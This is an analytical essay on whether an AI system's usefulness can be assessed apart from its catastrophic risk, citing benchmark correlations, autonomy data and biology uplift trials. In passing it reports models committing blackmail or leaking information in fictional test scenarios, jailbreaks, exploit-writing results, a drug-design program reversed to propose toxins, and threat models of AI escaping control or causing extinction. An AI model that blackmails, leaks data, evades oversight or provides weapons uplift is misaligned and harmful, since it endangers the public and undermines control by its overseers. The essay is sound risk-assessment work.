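# Can an AI system's usefulness be judged apart from its catastrophic risk? Capability, autonomy and who is in charge

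## The terms and the questions to ask of a system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems plan car journeys, propose new medicines, answer questions and write software. Some of the people who build and study them think the most advanced systems could also contribute to a catastrophe, either because somebody uses one to do enormous harm or because one acts in ways its makers cannot stop. Since at least 2011 and 2012, when writers on AI safety began arguing over "tool AI" (a system that works out answers or plans and leaves all action to people), people have disagreed about whether an AI system can be very useful without being dangerous. Those who think it can't argue that whatever makes a system useful also makes it dangerous.

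The claim that a system can be very useful without being dangerous can mean three things. The weakest is that usefulness does not imply danger, which a single useful and harmless system, such as a route planner, is enough to prove. The second is that people can assess usefulness and danger with different evidence. For example, they could measure usefulness by hours saved, and danger by testing how much further a would-be poisoner gets with the system's help. This could hold even if every useful system turned out to be dangerous, just as height and weight are measured separately even though tall people tend to be heavy. The strongest claim is that builders can get the usefulness without the danger. A route planner is little evidence for this, because the people who deny it are worried about systems that can do most of a skilled person's work.

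### What a model can do and what people let it do

Usefulness is how much a system helps people get what they want, compared with whatever they would otherwise use. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the resources it needs. A chess program that beats every human player is very capable but no use to a hospital, while many offices could not run without a tool as simple as a spreadsheet.

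The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content, from a system, which is one or more models joined to other components, such as a chat interface. Most of a system's capability comes from the model's training and stays with the model when it is used in another product. Surrounding software can add to that capability, as when a model gets a calculator and its mathematics improves. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, allows for this by treating a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in use.

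Autonomy is how far a deployed system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) note that a developer can decide how much autonomy to give a system without changing its capabilities or working environment. They grade the levels by the user's role, from operator to observer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence that capability alone does not set a system's autonomy. It examined how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic also timed how long Claude Code worked before it stopped. The median stretch barely changed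 from about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. That rise was smooth across the releases of new models, whereas it should have jumped with each release if capability alone set autonomy.

Anthropic concedes that stretch length is a rough proxy for autonomy, and autonomy is not cleanly separate from capability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People seem to give more freedom to a system that does better. The model's own behaviour also affects how autonomously it works. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. A more capable model may well end up with more autonomy,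 but somebody still has to grant it, so an assessor who knows only which model a product runs on does not know how much autonomy the product has.

Affordances are the tools, accounts, money, networks and machines a system can access. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that identical models can carry different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and another uses tools or feeds into important decisions. Limiting a system to read-only access to a database removes one way it could do damage, but it could still do damage through people who act on its output.

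Their paper is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, but one of its many formulas makes a useful point. They write a system's potential to cause serious effects by acting on its own as

Π = g(C, A, X, P, S),

where C is capability, A autonomy, X external access, P persistence (how long the activity continues) and S strategic competence (how well the system copes when others respond to it). They leave the function g unspecified, and they do not assume that raising any one input always raises the danger. They also confine the formula to systems acting on their own. That restriction matters. Suppose someone multiplied the five together and called the product "risk". A chat assistant that patiently helped a poisoner would score close to zero, on account of its low autonomy.

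### What a system tends to do, and for whom

Propensity is how likely a system is to behave in a certain way when it could. A bank clerk who could embezzle but never does, for example, has the capability but a low propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes this distinction when it discusses loss of control, separating the study of which control-undermining capabilities a system has from the study of how often and why it uses them.

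Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to keep working towards an outcome despite obstacles. It is easy to confuse with autonomy. A backup script that runs unsupervised every night has some autonomy but little goal-directedness, since it stops when the disk is full. An assistant whose user approves every step has little autonomy, but it may still be goal-directed enough to propose a fourth way around a locked file after three have failed.

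Goal-directedness is also hard to tell from capability, since a system that fails every time may lack either the goal or the skill. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used subtasks to measure what each model could do, then tested whether it used those abilities in larger tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most models did not use them fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of an agent navigating grids with varying numbers of obstacles, gives the same warning about confusing capability with goal-directedness. For an assessor, this means that a system that gives up today because it cannot find a way round an obstacle may not give up after its next upgrade.

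The director is the person or body whose instructions a system carries out. A system often has several directors, and they can want different things. The developer trains in standing rules, a company that builds a product on the model may add its own, and the user types the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of the developer, the user, a community or society. A system can therefore do exactly what its director asks and still be a disaster for everyone else.

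"Agent" is the loosest of these terms. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in their survey. They quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The Anthropic study of Claude Code used a third, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A program that asks permission before every command is an agent under this third definition but may not be one under OpenAI's. It is simplest to use "agent" for a system that carries out actions in pursuit of a task, and to ask separately how much autonomy it has.

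### Four systems to compare

Four systems can serve as test cases. A route planner suggests ways to drive from one place to another. A drug-design program proposes molecules that might work as medicines. A chat assistant answers questions and drafts text on almost any subject. A coding agent with internet access writes and runs software.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
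| Route planner | Narrow: finding routes | None; the driver decides | The driver |
| Drug-design program | Narrow: proposing molecules | None; chemists decide what to make | The research team |
| Chat assistant | Broad: explaining, planning, writing, coding | Low; it answers and waits | The user, within the developer's rules |
| Coding agent | Broad, and it can carry out its own plans on computers | High; it may take many steps between approvals | Whoever sets the task, within the developer's rules |

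The chat assistant and the coding agent may run on the same model. If so, nearly all the difference in risk between them comes from autonomy and affordances, and a safety test of the model alone would miss that difference.

The route planner and the drug-design program, by contrast, are both narrow, and neither acts. Yet only the drug-design program has an obvious use for someone planning mass murder, because knowing which molecules poison people helps both chemists trying to avoid them and anyone trying to make them. This is called dual use, meaning that the same skill serves harmless and harmful ends, and the autonomy column doesn't show it.

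A high autonomy rating is not in itself a sign of danger. Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from 1 to 10, once for autonomy and once for the harm that could follow if something went wrong. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Using autonomy as a proxy for risk would therefore rank these two tasks in the wrong order. However, these are a model's ratings, Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and a sodium spill would fall far short of a catastrophe.

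### How much harm is catastrophic

Developers do not agree on how much harm counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. These thresholds come from *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which also counts serious injuries towards the 50, and OpenAI notes that its internal framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term in its plain meaning, with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and the company addresses the statutory definition in separate documents.

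The choice of definition changes which systems qualify. If the coding agent stole $2 billion from one company with no meaningful human oversight, that would be a catastrophe under the California definition. It almost certainly would not be one under Anthropic's, since the world's financial system can absorb a loss of that size. Now suppose hundreds of millions of people and most public offices came to rely on chat assistants until nobody could effectively overrule them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of scenario "passive loss of control". It could amount to a fundamental destabilisation of global systems without any single incident whose deaths or financial losses could be counted.

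The drug-design program falls outside the California definition for another reason. The law covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, which excludes a small specialised program whatever molecules it can propose. The route planner is excluded too, although it might meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties if it sent a line of evacuees into a wildfire. Apart from the size of the model, such accidents are excluded because the law counts only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

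Those kinds of incident correspond roughly to two routes to harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses the system to cause. Loss of control is harm from a system's own conduct that the people responsible did not intend and cannot reliably stop. The law does not count information if people could get substantially the same thing publicly from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The test is therefore one of uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the system than with the other means available. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so whether a model's contribution to a given number of deaths falls within the definition can depend on who directs the model.

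A higher threshold for catastrophe makes it easier to argue that useful systems can be safe, so people on each side of that argument have an interest in where it is set. Sienicki and Sienicki set the highest threshold, for what they call an existential outcome: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Even a disaster that killed billions might not qualify. They are right that evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of these outcomes, but such a high threshold would be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to switch a system on. Catastrophic risk is better understood as the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or the breakdown of major institutions. This definition is much closer to Anthropic's than to California's, and it can include company thresholds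 for particular dangers.

To judge a particular system, an assessor starts with what its usefulness shows about its capabilities, tests how much it would help a person who means harm, tests what it does when it acts on its own, and establishes who directs it. The assessor needs these answers before asking whether a safer design, such as limiting the system to advice, would remove the danger and keep the system useful enough that people go on using it. The decision about whether and how to deploy the system comes last, because a good result on one of these questions may not make up for a bad one on another.

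## What a system's usefulness says about its danger

Whether a system's usefulness alone should worry an assessor depends mostly on what kind of system it is. Some systems are useful because of a single skill, while others are useful because of skills that would help with almost anything, including crimes.

### The case for separation

Like the route planner, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is a narrow system that is useful but offers few ways to cause a catastrophe. It saves biologists laborious experiments. Neither system can write a letter, break into a computer or make plans outside its own subject, and a route planner that gets better at finding routes comes no closer to doing any of these things.

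In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) points out that the programs that play games, study proteins and drive cars have little to do with large language models, the text-generating models behind chat assistants and coding agents. He thinks agents can be safe too, since millions of software developers use them with few problems. He attributes the summer 2026 attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to reckless experiments in which OpenAI removed restrictions and added dangerous features.

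He is right about narrow systems, with exceptions such as the drug-discovery program that proposed poisons when researchers asked it to, but few people dispute this point. His point about agents supports his opponents more than he acknowledges. If a common kind of agent became harmful partly because its restrictions were removed, it presumably already had some of the ability to do harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) would also cover general systems. They regard AI as a tool, like electricity and the internet, that people can and should keep control of. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into capability and power. They define power as the ability to change the world, and argue that humans owe theirs much more to tools than to raw brainpower. On this view, a more capable model is not automatically more powerful, because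 someone has to give it access and authority. The controls they list include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

The essay is less reassuring about catastrophe than it may sound. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and do not try to estimate the probability of others. Someone could accept their median and still think there is a one in twenty chance of disaster, which most people would consider far too high.

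Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that intelligence alone does not make a system dangerous. A system may excel at mathematics or software engineering but have little influence outside the place where people use it. Their earlier formula included autonomy and access, and they add the authority people have delegated to a system and its coordination with other systems and institutions. A test of cognitive ability measures none of these.

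The same reasoning applies to unimpressive systems. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system with limited ability can have large effects if enough people deploy it or if it occupies a critical position. Their argument therefore supports separating intelligence from danger, but it doesn't justify assuming that a narrow system is safe.

People tend to hand power to whatever is useful, which weakens the distinction between capability and power. Power can shift this way without anyone seizing it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection. The post takes Narayanan to expect AI to make most of the decisions now made by an executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what role would then be left for human brains. Its author worries about having misunderstood the view. Still, the tendency appears on a small scale in Claude Code, where Anthropic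 found that experienced users let the system approve its own actions more often than new users did.

### Skills that serve both ends

The case against separating usefulness from catastrophic risk is that the skills that make a general system useful can also make it dangerous. Planning a product launch or a kidnapping means breaking a goal into steps, foreseeing obstacles and revising when something fails. A programmer has to find a software flaw before repairing it, and an attacker has to find it before exploiting it. Persuasion helps doctors get patients to take medicine and helps fraudsters get people to hand over their savings. A developer who removed these skills would remove much of what customers pay for.

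In coding, the training that makes a system useful can also make it dangerous, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and it gained its skill at them from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on 898 software flaws that developers had already repaired. Given two hours for each, Mythos Preview produced a working attack through the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic gives this ability as one of its main reasons for not releasing the model generally.

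Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner cybersecurity exercises. When testers gave Mythos Preview network access and told it to attack, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Both sets of tests measure capability, since the testers asked for the attacks. They do not show that the model would attack anyone without being told to.

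In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) extends the argument from skills to goals. It starts from the leading companies' stated aim of building AI that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. MIRI thinks AI that far surpassed humans would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones, and that building it with anything like today's methods would probably end in human extinction. If MIRI is right, the most useful system anyone could build would also be the most dangerous. But this forecast concerns systems beyond human level, so it is much less useful for assessing a coding assistant on sale today.

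### What the test scores show

If the same skills make a model both useful and dangerous, models that do well on general tests should also do well on tests of dangerous ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this with chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each model a capability score based on its results on 12 general benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The score was the model's position on the single dimension along which the models' results differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation.

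They compared that score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes as nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them, and the score reflects a model's knowledge rather than which requests it would refuse.

The two rankings of models were very similar. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means no consistent relation. The correlation between general capability and hazardous knowledge was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues print these figures with a minus sign because they count hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety. The capability score had a correlation of 0.78 with a graduate-level science exam and 0.89 with a test of understanding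 long passages, so hazardous knowledge tracked general ability about as closely as ordinary exam results did. A developer who makes a model better at everything should expect it to know more about weapons too, unless they take steps to prevent that.

The models date from 2024 or earlier and ranged from very small to some of the largest then available for download. Correlations tend to be higher across such a wide range. Height, for example, predicts basketball skill better in a whole town than among professional players. The correlation could be much weaker among today's leading models, which are closer in capability. Also, choosing the right answer to a question about a pathogen is not the same as being able to make the pathogen.

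In a newer study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They also found that models that did well on capability tests tended to behave worse on the tests labelled "unsafe behavior". They then tested whether one underlying trait could predict a model's answers on a pair of tests as well as two separate traits could. For pairs of capability tests, using two traits improved the predictions by only 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was hardly larger, at 0.016, when an unsafe-behaviour test was paired with a capability test. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

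Tests of what models do, rather than what they know, give much less consistent results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. The more knowledgeable models were better at simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They were also somewhat more likely to commit blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. But knowledge had almost no relation to whether a model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.

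*PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity for dangerous behaviour with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Those votes probably measure usefulness better than any exam does. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety was about 0.10, so the models people preferred were about as safe as the rest.

In the table below, a plus sign means that more capable models did worse on safety.

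| Compared with general ability or rating | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | +0.81 to +0.88 | Ren and colleagues |
| Giving in to jailbreaks, three methods | +0.28 to +0.43 | Ren and colleagues |
| Giving in to jailbreaks, a different test | −0.08 | Wang and colleagues |
| Blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios | +0.44 | Wang and colleagues |
| Dangerous propensities overall | about −0.10 | *PropensityBench* |

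I would put little weight on any single figure in the lower rows.

Wang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between two safety tests across seven models, but it disappeared across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Persuasion is even less straightforward. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) calls its exact link to general capability unclear. It cites an experiment by Zaman and colleagues with six models in six settings, in which the models that manipulated most in one setting were rarely the most manipulative in another. The average correlation between settings was 0.055. If this result holds more widely, it makes little sense to call a model manipulative without specifying the setting.

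A high general score is therefore good evidence that a system could help with something dangerous, but poor evidence about whether it would. It is also imperfect evidence of usefulness. Narayanan makes this point in a set of slides, using the example of AI passing the bar exam, because lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The strong correlations are between danger and capability, so they link danger to usefulness only to the extent that capability makes a system useful.

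General scores can also miss sudden jumps in one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. General capability is also a less reliable guide to cyber skill for models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. An assessor who knows a model's general score can therefore estimate its cyber skill only to within several months of progress. That is not very precise, because cyber skill can change a lot in that time. Cheng and colleagues report that the strongest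 models of February 2026 could barely develop attacks even with most defences switched off, and that spring Mythos Preview could attack some of the world's most widely used software.

### Whether a weak system could change the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued more broadly in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that no AI too weak to be dangerous could stop everyone else from building one that would destroy the world. He was answering people who hoped to use a weak AI in this way. He reasoned that stopping every other dangerous project on Earth would take more power than such a system could supply, and added that nobody had managed to name a counterexample.

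An AI system can be useful in ordinary ways without such power, for example by helping a hospital read scans. If Yudkowsky's claim is true, a system able to save the world would be dangerous, but it does not follow that every useful system is. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also disputed the claim's starting point. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, published the same month, he argued that no single decisive act is necessary and that AI could lower the risk gradually, for instance by advancing safety research and demonstrating the dangers convincingly.

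The reply works for the hospital's scan reader, but people often buy far more capability than their task needs, because one general model is cheaper and more convenient than ten narrow programs. A firm that only wants its invoices sorted may end up with a model that can also break into networks. Yudkowsky's argument is also stronger when the promised benefits are greater. If a developer says its system will do the work of every scientist, an assessor can fairly ask what else it could do.

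### One hundred invented systems

A made-up example shows how usefulness can be correlated with danger and still be a poor guide to it. Of 100 systems, 80 are narrow and 20 are general. Forty of the narrow systems are useful, and one of those is dangerous. Sixteen of the general systems are useful, and eight of those are dangerous. None of the useless systems is dangerous.

| | Systems | Useful | Useful and dangerous | Danger among useful systems |
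|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| General | 20 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 56 | 9 | 16% |

An assessor who knows nothing about a system should put the chance that it is dangerous at 9%. Learning that it is useful raises this to 16%. Learning next that it is narrow lowers the chance to 2.5%, while learning instead that it is general raises it to 50%. Usefulness and danger are linked partly because 80% of general systems are useful, compared with 50% of narrow ones.

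When an assessor knows nothing about a system, the uncertainty over whether it is dangerous is about 0.44 bits, measured as entropy. Knowing whether the system is general removes 38% of that uncertainty on average, and knowing whether it is useful removes 18%. Knowing both removes 48%, so in this example most of the information comes from generality, but usefulness still adds some.

Even that modest contribution depends on the assumption that useless systems are never dangerous. If two of the four useless general systems were dangerous as well, half of the general systems would be dangerous whether they were useful or not, and knowing that one was useful would not help an assessor predict whether it was dangerous. An assessor who examined only the general systems would also miss the one dangerous narrow system, which might be the one that designs molecules.

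### Two common errors

A system that makes silly mistakes could still be dangerous, because AI may not acquire abilities in the order that humans do. MIRI expects weak AI systems to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and a system like that could botch simple arithmetic and still find a flaw in a bank's software.

A system that often fails can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success. Mythos Preview failed to produce the intended attack on more than four in five of the 898 flaws, and Anthropic still thought it too risky for general release. If each attempt had a 17% chance of working and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about an 84% chance of at least one success. Mistakes offer more protection when every step of a plan must go right, since a ten-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each step works only about a third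 of the time. But mistakes are also dangerous in themselves when people follow a system's advice without checking it.

A system that helps someone every day is not necessarily safe. Daily use is evidence of safety, but mostly for ordinary requests from a person who means no harm, and even for those requests it cannot rule out rare failures. Someone who has had 1,000 sessions without a serious problem can be 95% confident only that the rate of such problems is below about three in 1,000. A widely used system would have far more than 1,000 sessions a day, so even a lower rate than three in 1,000 could mean serious problems every day.

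Mythos Preview is another example of a useful model that may be dangerous. Anthropic says in a risk report that its staff use the model heavily for coding and other work, and the report also examines whether such a model could tamper with the company's systems or decisions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a blog post, quotes Anthropic's description of it as its "best-aligned model" to date and adds that the company also considers it the most dangerous because of its capabilities. These judgements are compatible because a model can be less likely than its predecessors to misbehave and still do more damage when it does, or when someone with bad intentions gets hold of it.

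## Testing what the system adds to a person who means harm

A system that never acts on its own can still contribute to mass murder. A person picks the target, obtains the materials and carries out the attack, while the system supplies a skill the person lacks. Making the system ask for approval doesn't prevent this, because the person wants its answer and does the rest by hand. An assessor therefore has to determine the uplift, which is what the system adds to what the person could do without it.

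Uplift depends on the person as much as on the system. A chat assistant that explains basic laboratory work offers little to a professional chemist and a lot to a beginner. A drug-design program helps the chemist much more, because a beginner could do almost nothing with the molecules it proposes.

### The drug-design program that proposed poisons

A widely discussed demonstration of dual use began when the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, to explain how people could misuse AI in drug discovery. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers' admission that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program that normally penalised molecules for being toxic and made it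 reward them instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

Nobody made any of the molecules the program proposed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program. It did not show that the new molecules are poisonous. The program also proposed some real weapons, which suggests that its predictions had some value, but the toxicity of the other molecules is still only a prediction.

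Making a substance and using it as a weapon are separate barriers, and the experiment tested neither. Von Csefalvay (2022) agreed in *A different shade of grey*, a critique published a few weeks later, that reversing the program was easy, but he thought the danger very low. He argued that no model could reliably predict whether a given molecule was practical to manufacture, and that a weapon needs physical properties that a toxicity score does not measure. He also doubted that anyone needed new poisons, since the old ones are lethal enough. The program therefore added little uplift, because the people who could use its output already had other ways to kill.

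That argument depends on manufacture staying difficult. Urbina and colleagues had already warned that companies make molecules to order with few checks. More recently, a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, warned that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals, and that automated laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill (OPCW, 2026). Such laboratories are still mostly in advanced research centres, so this is a forecast. The 2022 experiment is still strong evidence of dual use, but it is very weak evidence of uplift because it had no comparison group and produced only computer designs.

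### What an uplift test has to specify

An uplift test compares people who have the system with similar people who don't. Without the second group, the result is almost impossible to interpret. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, describes a one-hour exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to causing a pandemic. The students found a worrying amount, but there was no comparison group using a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added.

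The comparison group needs the tools that a person who means harm would already have, such as the internet, videos and textbooks. A test that takes these away will exaggerate how much the AI system helps. A test on novices can miss help that only an expert could use. The result also depends on whether the test measures correct answers, written plans or finished laboratory work. Correct answers are the easiest of these to measure but the furthest from actual harm.

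Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio,

R = p₁ / p₀,

where p₁ is the success rate with the system and p₀ the rate without it. A large ratio can come from a tiny change. Going from one success in a million attempts to four in a million gives R = 4, as does going from 20% to 80%. The expected number of successful attacks is N × p, where N is the number of people who try and p is each one's chance of success. Trials measure only p. Sandbrink warns that an assistant could also raise N by making a difficult feat look achievable, and if it doubled p and tripled N, successful attacks would become six times as common although the trial would report a ratio of 2.

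### Novices in the laboratory and at the keyboard

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of novices doing this kind of work in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

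For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The people judging the results did not know who had used an AI model, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. This null result doesn't rule much out, because with so few finishers the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

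The partial results favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a modest reduction to somewhat more than a doubling.

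The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with models and with the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each under one of these conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them.

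The novices also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' lead may have come from having more time. Most of the written results also come from only ten people, which is a small group however many questions each answered.

| What the trial measured | Ratio, with models to without | 95% interval |
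|---|---|---|
| Finishing the core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Success at a typical laboratory task, pooled estimate (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Accuracy on computer-based biology problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

Both trials used models of the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models cannot explain the gap. It more likely comes from differences in the work.

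Some of that work depends on manual skill. Sandbrink distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people rarely write down. A text assistant largely can't teach muscle memory, such as the feel of handling a pipette, but it can more easily pass on undocumented tweaks to a procedure, since someone could put them into words. The laboratory trial fits this account fairly well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

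Novices also struggle to ask for what they need. Experts write the questions in standard biology tests, using the right technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the hardest laboratory task, assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models sent in their first requests for supplies sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right things. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in tasks done on a computer, where models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. If novices weren't getting all the help the models could give, practice might increase uplift even if the models didn't improve. But in the laboratory trial, the people who used models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

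A question tests only one step of a project, but failure at any step is enough to make the whole project fail. Suppose a novice has a 60% chance of completing the first stage, 20% for the second and 50% for the third, which gives a 6% chance of finishing. An assistant that raises the first stage to 75% increases the chance of finishing only to 7.5%, but one that raises the second stage to 40% doubles it to 12%. An assessor should therefore look hardest at whichever step stops most people. A model could improve at the easy steps for years with little effect on the outcome, then provide much more uplift in a single release that gets the hard step right.

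For this reason the laboratory trial is less reassuring about current models than about the ones it tested, which are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and they point to newer assistants built for biology that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. The trial also made the task easier than a real attack by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, but harder by stopping after eight weeks, when a real attacker could keep going.

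Developers have often had to make decisions with weaker evidence. In Anthropic's internal trials, novices got notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Such a result justifies caution, but a better plan on paper is closer to the outcome Zhang measured than to the one Hong measured.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

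The novice trials used chat models, which produce explanations. Biological design models are trained on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences, and they produce designs. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that the two mainly create different risks, because chat models let more people do what experts can already do, while design models give experts abilities that nobody had before.

Sandbrink illustrated the first risk with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to produce biological weapons in the 1990s. Its chief scientist was a trained virologist who had the relevant written procedures and still failed at a key step. An assistant that could troubleshoot the experiment might have got him past it. The second risk is that a skilled team could design a pathogen worse than any that has evolved. Sandbrink called both risks largely speculative and added that design models were still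 limited to proteins with fairly simple functions.

They have since moved beyond single proteins. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that researchers have used models trained on genomes to help generate entire new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, which has led to concern about similar work on viruses that infect people. The same article describes models that increasingly predict results scientists once had to obtain by trial and error in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most probably have little to do with weapons, so the count measures how much an assessor would have to examine, not how much danger there is.

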